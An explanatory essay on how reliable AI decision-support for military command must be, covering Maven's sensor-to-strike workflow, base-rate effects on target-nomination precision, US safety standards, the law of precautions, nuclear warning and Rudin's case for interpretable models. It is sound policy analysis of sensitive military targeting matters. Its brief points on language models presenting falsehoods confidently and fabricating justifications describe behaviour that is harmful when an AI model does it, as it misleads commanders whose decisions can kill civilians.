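# Reliability requirements for AI in military command decisions, and the case against opaque models

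## What command decision-support systems do, and what reliable and opaque mean

A military decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. It takes over some of the work that commanders' staffs have long done, such as sorting reports, marking possible targets on a map, ranking threats by urgency and drafting plans. The best-known example is the American Maven Smart System. Ukraine uses a system named Delta, Israel uses Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own.

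Many of these systems contain models that derived their rules from data, and for some kinds of model nobody can trace how an input led to an output. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose users cannot tell from its inner workings why it gave a particular output. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reached an output. Those who would accept opaque models in command decisions argue that measured performance is what matters. Their opponents reply that a commander who cannot see the reasons for advice cannot tell when it is wrong, and that no test covers every situation that will arise in a war. Which side is right may well depend on the task the software performs and on what people mean by "reliable".

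### Where software enters the chain of command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI for national security, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. Orders pass from the president through a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a region or function) to the unit that fires, and information travels back up the chain. People at several points in the chain receive advice from software.

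A command decision-support system first fuses intelligence, which means it collects drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports, works out which of them concern the same object, and shows the result on one map. It may then make a nomination, which is a target or action proposed for human approval. It may also rank threats. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of an air defender who sees the airborne objects that might be dangerous together with the friendly units able to intercept them. Finally, the system may propose a course of action, which is a plan for dealing with the situation. The same paper describes how software could help a combatant commander by highlighting unusual behaviour by an adversary, assessing the risk and suggesting ways to deter it.

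The kind of advice needed changes at higher levels of command. An air defender asks about objects in the sky, while a combatant commander asks about another government's intentions. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let staff ask a machine a wider range of questions. *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), an MIT Technology Review excerpt published by the Genetic Literacy Project, quotes a Defense Department official who said that the military might give a generative AI system a list of targets and ask which to strike first, with humans vetting the answer.

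### The Maven Smart System, from sensor to approval

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System, which news reports tend to conflate. Maven is the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets in images. The Maven Smart System is the software platform on which users see the models' output alongside much other data.

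From the Pentagon's public demonstrations and other accounts, the path from a sensor to a strike runs roughly as follows.

1. Data arrives from many feeds. The deployment at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 separate sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and video for objects of interest, and a labelled yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen.
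3. An analyst reviews the label and confirms or corrects it.
4. The platform links the detection to other evidence. In an illustration that Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, relays from The Economist, someone in Iran mentions on Telegram that a missile launcher has passed their house, and Maven matches the post with satellite data on emissions from military radios to generate a target.
5. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
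6. A person selects an option and orders the strike. The authority to do so belongs to the commander or to someone the commander has delegated.
7. Sensor feeds show the effects, and staff assess the damage.

Software can combine some of these steps. According to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Palantir representatives said in May 2026 that parts of the platform can be automated so that an operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet.

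The figure most often quoted in Maven's favour comes from exercises of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. According to Hvylya, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on Maven, gave a smaller reduction in staff for a different task, planning an operation on the scale of that war with one-tenth of the manpower. Both figures measure labour, not the share of target nominations that were wrong. The CSIS account credits Maven with speeding up decisions without loss of rigour, but it doesn't give that share either.

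Three kinds of component matter for judging the system, because they fail in different ways. The first kind, image classifiers, take an image and output a label and a location. Developers usually train them on specialised military data for one narrow task, and they typically fail by mislabelling an object or missing it.

The databases, and the software that joins them, hold the positions of friendly forces and civilians, and the range and fuel of available weapons. Most of this is ordinary record-keeping. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time getting the data together, so the joining software may be as useful to a headquarters as the AI. A database fails when an entry is out of date or was wrong from the start, and a better classifier does not correct those errors.

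The language models came later, through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask it questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that such models can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. The public evidence on the language models is thinner than for the rest of the platform, and consists largely of interviews, company documents and a 2023 demonstration of capabilities that Palantir was still planning. When CSIS described the system, it was using Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon had already ordered its vendors to remove after a contract dispute. Palantir says its software can work with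 many models. If so, the model a headquarters uses could be replaced without any visible change on its screens, and the old test results would not apply to the new model.

### What "reliable" commits a system to

NSPM-11 requires that all AI the national security agencies adopt be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines the four words this way:

- Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
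- Robustness is the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

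The definition of reliability means little until someone specifies its two open terms, "as required" and "given conditions". A classifier that finds 95 per cent of armoured vehicles in desert imagery is reliable if the requirement was 90 per cent in deserts. How well it performs in snow is a question of robustness. A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have shown it to work and for which an authority has approved it. The evidence usually goes into an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions.

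None of the four definitions requires anyone to understand why a system gave a particular output. Steerability comes closest because it concerns internal behaviour, but developers can shape a model's behaviour through training without being able to interpret the trained model. Controllability requires monitoring, but a person can monitor the outcomes of an opaque model. Such a model could therefore satisfy the wording of NSPM-11.

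The Department of Defense addresses interpretability in its rules on test and evaluation, the formal trials that establish whether a system works. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines it as "the degree to which decisions made by the model can be interpreted by humans". Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree, but the manual sets no minimum. The definition also doesn't specify which humans, although a data scientist with a week to study a model can interpret far more than a watch officer with two minutes. A separate provision partly addresses this by requiring testers to evaluate how far the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope.

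The manual also carries over the department's principle that AI be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods and data sources. The department postponed applying the manual to generative AI until test procedures mature, so the manual's definition of interpretability does not formally apply to the language models attached to Maven, which are probably the hardest part of the platform to interpret.

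### Three sources of opacity

People call a system a black box for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

In most technical writing, a model is called opaque because it is too complex for a person to follow. Military systems use models that range from linear formulas and decision trees, which a person can read line by line, to deep neural networks, in which an output depends on a very large number of learned parameters. Even someone with access to every parameter of a large network cannot follow how it reaches an answer. One remedy is to choose a simpler model. Another is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself, though it may not match what drove the output. If neither remedy works, testers can try to learn from trials how the model behaves, without knowing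 why.

A vendor's secrecy can make even a decision tree opaque. The company knows how its product works, or could find out, but the contract gives the customer no right to look. The Department of Defense tells its test organisations to seek contract terms that give them access to training and validation data, model architectures, trained parameters, and the developer's training methods. A programme office that signs without those terms has bought an opaque system, whatever kind of model it contains. The contract clauses that NSPM-11 demands prevent a supplier from disabling a system, or from materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval, but a supplier could comply with them while disclosing nothing about how the model works.

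A workflow can also hide where its data came from. In the Telegram illustration, a commander might see a single marker on a map, produced by a rule that matches a stranger's post with a satellite reading. The marker could look the same even if the post was a week old or planted by an enemy. This problem would remain even if every model in the system were perfectly interpretable. Much military data is also hard to trace from the start. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that planners of air operations and ammunition supply depend on information kept in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

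Record-keeping is the remedy for hidden data. The Pentagon's test manual requires a history of data and model versions, as well as data cards, which document how a dataset was collected and processed. These records mainly describe the data used to build and test a model. But a commander looking at a nomination needs the source and date of each item behind it, and the interface has to carry these details from the first step to the last.

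### Checking a label and judging a plan

When a classifier marks an object as a missile launcher, testers can check the label by looking again with a better camera or by comparing it with imagery that experts have already marked. They can therefore count errors, and the Department of Defense defines the usual counts. In an invented example, a classifier examines 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. It marks 60 vehicles as launchers, 45 of them correctly.

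| Measure | How to work it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels ÷ all vehicles | 980 ÷ 1,000 = 98% |
| Precision | Launchers correctly marked ÷ all vehicles marked | 45 ÷ 60 = 75% |
| Recall | Launchers correctly marked ÷ all launchers | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
| False alarm rate | Harmless vehicles marked ÷ all harmless vehicles | 15 ÷ 950 = 1.6% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this classifier as 98 per cent accurate even though one in four of its nominations is a harmless vehicle. But anyone with the test data can compute all four numbers without knowing how the model works, which is the best reason to tolerate opacity in a classifier.

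There is no such count for a language model that proposes plans. Several plans may be good, and equally experienced officers may disagree about which is best. The commander carries out only one, so nobody learns how the others would have ended. Even the outcome of the chosen plan is weak evidence of its quality, since a bad plan can succeed through luck or an enemy's mistake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A missile's flight time can be predicted from physical laws, but predicting what the enemy will do involves human interactions, and some of that uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes.

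CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications, and make users more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation. This worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other available information should have led to doubt. Unlike a classifier's yellow box, a language model's plan comes with fluent reasons, which a reader can easily mistake for the reasoning that produced it.

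The division has exceptions. Users can check much of a language model's output, for example by comparing a summary with its source document or a plan's fuel and distances with the database. Some labels, by contrast, are hard to check. Observers can see from the air whether a vehicle is a truck, but they may never learn whether its driver is a combatant, even after the strike.

### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

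American policy classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the targets. The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Decision-support software does not engage targets, so on its face it falls outside both categories, and the directive's requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not directly govern it. The testing rules are broader, since the test manual classifies any software that uses AI, even in part, as an AI-enabled system. The law of armed conflict binds the people who order an attack whether their advice came from a machine or a staff officer.

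Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows how much this line depends on policy. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but in the field an operator makes the final call on each engagement, so it counts as semi-autonomous. According to the article, it is also unclear where the directive would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's reading of internal Pentagon documents, describes new targeting doctrine that would permit a later shift to systems in which AI initiates actions under human supervision. A Pentagon official said that current technology does not select and strike targets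 by itself.

Autonomy and opacity are separate properties. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defences, which could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on. They used expert systems, which followed rules that people had written and could read. A language model that drafts a plan for a general cannot fire weapons, but nobody can follow how it arrived at the plan. The safeguard is the general's approval, which works only if the general has the time, information and inclination to reject a bad plan.

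## Setting the requirement for each kind of decision

Before a headquarters buys a system, someone has to specify which decision its advice will inform, how often that advice may be wrong, under what conditions that error rate must hold, and how confident testers must be that it does. These requirements differ so much between decisions that the same model can be good enough for one and dangerous for another.

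### Sorting decisions by what an error would cost

How reliable the software must be depends on four properties of the decision. The most important is severity, the worst that could happen if the commander acted on bad advice. Reversibility matters almost as much, since a commander can recall a drone sent to the wrong valley but not a shell that has been fired. The third is the time available, which limits how much checking anyone can do. The fourth is whether staff can check the advice independently, using evidence that never passed through the software.

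| Decision | Worst result of bad advice | Reversible? | Time | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look at a vehicle | Wasted flight | Yes | Minutes | The drone's camera |
| Route ammunition to a brigade | Shortage in battle | Usually | Hours or days | Stock records |
| Strike a nominated building | Civilian deaths | No | Minutes to days | Another sensor or source |
| Intercept an aircraft | An airliner shot down, or a missile let through | No | Seconds to minutes | Radio contact, a second radar |
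| Choose a campaign plan | Defeat or escalation | Partly | Days | Rival plans from the staff |
| Respond to a nuclear warning | Nuclear war | No | Minutes | Separate satellites and radars |

A model that is wrong half the time may still be useful for deciding where to send reconnaissance drones, because each flight checks a nomination and little is lost if the nomination is wrong. The same model would be unfit to nominate buildings for a strike in the next five minutes. Each use of a model therefore needs its own reliability requirement, including any new use of an existing model.

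Nobody can count the errors in a campaign plan, but a requirement can still cover the parts that staff can check. The requirement might be, for example, that every unit in the plan exists and that each claim about the enemy has a source and a date.

### What a 1 per cent false alarm rate means

Suppose a system screens 10,000 objects a day, of which 100 are valid targets. It finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other objects.

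- True nominations: 95 per cent of 100 targets = 95.
- False nominations: 1 per cent of 9,900 harmless objects = 99.
- Precision, the share of nominations that are true: 95 ÷ (95 + 99) = 49 per cent.

More than half of the nominations are wrong because the base rate, the share of valid targets among everything the system screens, is so low. Harmless objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so if the system wrongly nominates even a small fraction of them, those errors can outnumber the targets. Accuracy is again a misleading measure, since a system that never nominated anything would score slightly higher.

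For 95 per cent of nominations to be true, the 95 true ones may come with only 5 false ones. That is 5 out of 9,900 harmless objects, a false alarm rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one-twentieth of the original rate. In general, if *r* is the share of targets found, *b* the base rate and *p* the required precision, the highest tolerable false alarm rate is

*r* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

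The tolerable rate falls as targets become rarer. The table keeps the same system and changes only the number of targets.

| Valid targets in 10,000 objects | True nominations | False nominations | Precision | False alarm rate needed for 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% | 0.56% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.5 on average | 99.9 on average | 9% | 0.005% |

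A vendor could run a trial on a range where one object in ten is a target and truthfully report a precision of 91 per cent. In a quiet district with ten targets, the same software would be wrong in ten of every eleven nominations.

One common way to reduce false nominations is to raise the score required for a nomination, but the system then misses more targets. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.05 per cent and the share of targets found fell to 60 per cent, the system would produce 60 true and 5 false nominations a day and miss 40 targets, up from 5. In an air defence system, those missed targets could be incoming missiles.

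The other way is to add a second check. Suppose another sensor confirms 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of harmless objects. If its errors are unrelated to the first system's, about 90 true and 5 false nominations remain, and precision returns to 95 per cent. But if a decoy that fools the first sensor also fools the second, most of the gain disappears.

A usable requirement might then be that, in daylight imagery of dry terrain from a named sensor, with 50 to 200 targets per 10,000 objects, at least 95 per cent of the system's nominations are valid and it finds at least 90 per cent of targets. Testers would have to show both figures with 95 per cent confidence, on data the developer has never seen. The hardest case is 50 targets per 10,000 objects, when the false alarm rate must stay below about 0.024 per cent, and showing a rate that low takes thousands of trials.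 The requirement should also cover what happens outside those conditions, for instance that the system stops nominating targets when it snows.

### The American safety standard

American programmes grade hazards by MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). It has been amended once, by Change 1 in September 2023. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, the change added a definition of civilian harm and made reducing such harm one of the requirements that programmes must identify and pass on to suppliers.

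A newer edition has been in preparation for years. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the cover letter of a 2021 draft of edition F, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on machine learning. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, October 2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that edition F would follow only if the group recommended a revision and a Pentagon council approved it. Document Center's catalogue entry, *System Safety*, lists edition E with Change 1 as current, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited edition E in a safety supplement dated 1 May.

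The standard defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. A catastrophic mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps, such as an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, are less severe, and negligible ones are the least severe. The numbers in the left-hand column are examples from an appendix.

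| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

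This matrix fits command decisions poorly in at least two respects. It classes both one death and a nuclear war as catastrophic, so a programme that advises on large operations needs a finer scale, which the standard allows with formal approval. The result also depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose one false nomination a day survives review and ends in a strike on civilians. The rate is 1 in 10,000 per object screened, which counts as "remote" and makes the risk serious. If the unit is a day of operation, the same mishap is almost certain, so it counts as "frequent" and the risk is high. Programmes may choose flight hours, missile firings or years of service as the unit, and a requirement that doesn't specify one lets the supplier pick whichever gives the lowest risk rating.

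Under the standard, a risk is acceptable if the designated authority is willing to accept it, so the matrix does not determine what is acceptable either. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) contrasts this with civilian practice, which judges risk by the norms of an industry or society, and explains that a military authority may accept an unmitigated risk to get an urgently needed capability into combat.

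The Department of Defense replaced probability with another measure for software, reasoning that the failure rate of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". Slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, cite a stricter handbook rule, under which analysts must set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. This caution suits ordinary code, which fails where a programmer made a mistake. But testers can measure how often an image classifier errs, at least in conditions like those of the test.

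The standard uses five categories of control instead of probability. The category and the severity together determine how much analysis and testing the programme must do.

| Category | Role of the software | Work owed if a mishap could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
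| 2. Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone else to complete a command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same without the code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to prevent a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
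| 5. No safety impact | None that bears on safety | None |

Code analysis is a particular problem for opaque models because a neural network's code, though it may be short and readable, reveals little about the learned parameters that determine the network's behaviour. An analyst could formally complete the task and learn almost nothing about which objects the network will mislabel. If a programme leaves the work in the top two rows undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the work or seeks formal acceptance of a high risk. The standard therefore permits an opaque model if someone with the authority to accept that risk does so.

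### Whether advice is merely "influential"

Software that only advises a commander often does not belong in category 4 under the standard's own definitions. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. A wrong target nomination can kill people, which makes the information "safety-critical" and puts the software in category 3 or a stricter one. Confusingly, the standard also assigns a workload to category 4 at catastrophic severity, so a programme could easily file a nomination system there and do less analysis.

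*Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) interprets the categories more strictly. It limits category 4 to information that isn't urgent and whose loss would not cause a mishap. For category 3, it requires an independent second controller, human or machine. That controller must use different data, decide and act on its own, be built and operated separately, and fail independently. An officer who approves a nomination from the same image, with a yellow box already drawn around the vehicle, uses the same data as the software and may not be making a separate decision. The paper starts every function in category 1 and moves it to a less demanding category only when the design justifies it. By that method, nomination software without an independent check would stay in category 1 or 2, which require the most work.

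People can defer to such advice even when it is wrong. In a 1992 flight simulator experiment, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. The rate may differ in a headquarters, but if reviewers approved 75 per cent of the 99 false nominations in the example, about 74 a day would get through. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* links over-reliance on automated systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

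*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), however, found a sample from the United States Military Academy less susceptible to automation bias than the general public and better calibrated in its views of AI. That is a good reason not to assume that officers will approve whatever the system nominates. But a smaller bias can still let many errors through when the system makes 194 nominations a day, and the paper also notes that flawed use of AI can originate in the decisions of senior organisations. Even a careful officer can check little if headquarters allows 20 seconds for each approval.

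Even a perfectly calibrated officer would not fully address the concern under the standard. For hazards that could be catastrophic or critical, the Department of Defense advises programmes not to rely on procedures and training alone to reduce risk. It ranks these below design changes, engineered safeguards and warning devices.

The control categories, as Tran and colleagues interpret them, are also weak because they matter only when software fails to do its job. The system in the example produces 99 false nominations a day while performing exactly as specified. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes a method that covers such cases, called system-theoretic process analysis. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes too early or too late,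 or if it lasts too long. For a nomination, the analyst would find the missed launcher, the truck marked as a launcher, the warning that arrives after the missile, and the marker still on the map an hour after the launcher has left and a family has parked there. Mutuel, who works in the safety office of the US Army's aviation and missile command, conceded that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. The office planned to revise its criteria, including those for control authority.

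Until such revisions arrive, it is probably safest to rate software that nominates targets by the independent check that would still happen on the busiest day of a war. Doing the most demanding analysis for every map display would delay useful software for little benefit. But a program that ranks buildings for attack should get a lower rating only if its developers can name the second source of evidence and show that officers use it.

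### What the American, British and NATO principles require

None of the three sets of government principles for military AI compared here specifies an error rate. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. NATO's principles, part of its 2021 AI strategy, closely follow the American wording on reliability, but replace "effectiveness" with "robustness" and add that allies may use NATO or national certification procedures.

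The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) makes it compulsory to define performance targets for the operating context and to demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. The ministry expressly declines to provide a scale of dependability. It accepts that AI may make errors even in the conditions it was designed for, and requires limits on the system's behaviour, such as limits of place, time or function.

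The British directive comes closest to setting a numerical requirement when AI replaces an existing method. Teams must then consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable, and may aim to show that the new system is at least equivalent overall. This comparison requires measurements of the old method, so a ministry that has never counted its analysts' wrong nominations can't show that software does better. Even if the two look equivalent on average, the software may make new errors in a particular city or season.

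The three requirements for understanding differ mainly in emphasis. The American principle is traceability, which the Pentagon's test manual also demands, and NATO asks for AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent". The Ministry of Defence requires each group that deals with a system to understand it well enough, but acknowledges that it can be impossible to explain an individual decision in human terms. It gives priority instead to "the effectiveness and performance of these systems", so assurance must rest mainly on testing. This unusually plain official defence of opaque models is persuasive for a classifier with a well-measured error rate, but much less persuasive for a campaign plan.

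The ministry also recommends identifying what other sources of information an AI-advised operator has, and where that information comes from, to judge how much the advice will influence the operator. This addresses the weakness of the "influential" category quite directly. But it is only a recommendation, whereas a critical or severe ethical risk must go to top officials or ministers for approval.

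General principles can reasonably omit a numerical reliability requirement, since they cover personnel software as well as targeting. But if nobody sets one later, a programme can cite its compliance with all three sets of principles even when half of its nominations are false.

### The duty to take feasible precautions

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. They must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.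 The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The law therefore sets no error rate. An officer with two hours and a spare drone has to do more checking than one under fire. In the worked example, a nomination alone would be weak grounds for a strike, since it is slightly more likely to be false than true. If the officer has a second sensor and time to use it, the duty would ordinarily require checking the target with it.

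Even at a precision of 95 per cent, a commander knows that about 1 in 20 nominations is wrong but not which one, and the duty to verify applies to each attack. Opponents of opaque models can fairly argue that an officer needs reasons specific to the nominated building. Defenders can reply that the reasons may come from outside the model, such as from a fresh image or an intercepted call, and that human informants are opaque too. This reply holds as long as that other evidence exists. The duty to verify can also be a reason to use AI, because software that spots civilians whom analysts overlook would be a feasible precaution for a unit that has it.

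### Nuclear command

Governments have not accepted any measured reliability as enough to replace human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and two false warnings show why.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live system. Interceptor aircraft took off. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches, and within minutes judged the alarm false. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. He later admitted that he had been unsure. Sunlight reflected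 from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

Neither system used machine learning, and engineers could in principle have read every line of their code, but this transparency did not prevent the false alarms. The safeguard in 1979 was a separate source of data. The safeguard in 1983 was much weaker, because it depended on one person knowing that the system was immature and what a real attack would look like.

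The base rate is also far lower than in targeting. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack would come once in a century and the warning system would never miss one. If the system also gave one false alarm every ten years, ten alarms out of eleven would be false. For 95 per cent of alarms to be true, it could give only one false alarm in 1,900 years, and no peacetime trial could demonstrate a rate that low. Developers also have no recording of a real nuclear missile attack, so they must rely on simulations, exercises and test launches. Nuclear wargames with language models are simulations too.

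American law and policy keep people in control without specifying an error rate. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also covered earlier steps, with a commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. Neither text forbids AI from contributing to a warning or a plan.

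In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not set up inspections or specify how much of the information behind that decision may come from a machine. The results of the talks between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 are less clear. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports a broader claim by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

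The case for using AI in nuclear warning and planning is still serious. Leaders have only minutes to decide how to respond to a missile warning, and software that sorts sensor data faster could give them more of that time to think. It could also flag a faulty sensor or detect that an apparent attack matches an exercise file. In planning, it could compare routes, track which forces are available and find errors in a draft plan that tired officers would miss. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could improve decision-making in nuclear command, but that humans must still make the decisions.

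These benefits are strongest where people can check the output against something else, such as a list of available bombers or a sensor that has stopped responding, and weakest where a model merges all the evidence into a single probability of attack. If the crews at the radar sites in 1979 had seen only a merged figure, their separate check would have been worthless. A requirement for AI in nuclear warning should therefore preserve direct access to each sensor's data and forbid the same model from processing both the warning and the evidence officers would use to question it.

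## Choosing between an interpretable and an opaque model

An interpretable model allows a reviewer to find a bad rule before the system reaches a headquarters, and a commander to see what a recommendation left out. But it takes more work to build and makes more errors on some tasks. An opaque model is often quicker to train and is usually far more accurate on images and text, but its users must rely on test results and on explanations generated after the model has produced its output. The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model depends mostly on the data, and may be close to zero for many of the records a headquarters keeps.

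### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The best-known case against opaque models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She wrote about courts, hospitals and lenders, but most of her argument also applies to military command decisions.

A post-hoc explanation, in the usual sense, is a second model that imitates the first. Unless it imitates the original perfectly, in which case the original is unnecessary, it is wrong for some cases, and the user can't tell which. An explanation that matches the original's output 90 per cent of the time would be wrong for about 19 of the 194 daily nominations in the earlier targeting example. Even when the outputs match, the reasons may differ. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again.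 If the software uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, an explanation model could reproduce its predictions using race, which the software never used.

Rudin also argues that people need to combine a model's output with facts the model never received. COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but some may not know the score omits it. Similarly, a commander who has just heard from an aid agency that a convoy is carrying food may not know whether an opaque threat ranking already reflects the agency's report. If it does, adjusting the ranking would count the report twice.

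She also points out that a model with more inputs is more exposed to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With five inputs, the share would be about 5 per cent. Military staff who type unit reports into spreadsheets overnight are probably no more accurate than court clerks.

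Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter rule would forbid deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would suit defence procurement well, because the supplier would have to try interpretable methods and the buyer would learn how much performance it would lose by refusing the opaque model.

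### Measured gaps on tables of data

A more complex model is not necessarily more accurate, though many people assume it is. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 with a chart in which accuracy fell smoothly as explainability rose. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

Her own evidence comes mainly from structured data, meaning tables with clearly defined columns, such as age or fuel remaining. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by examining the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed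 just as well as black boxes.

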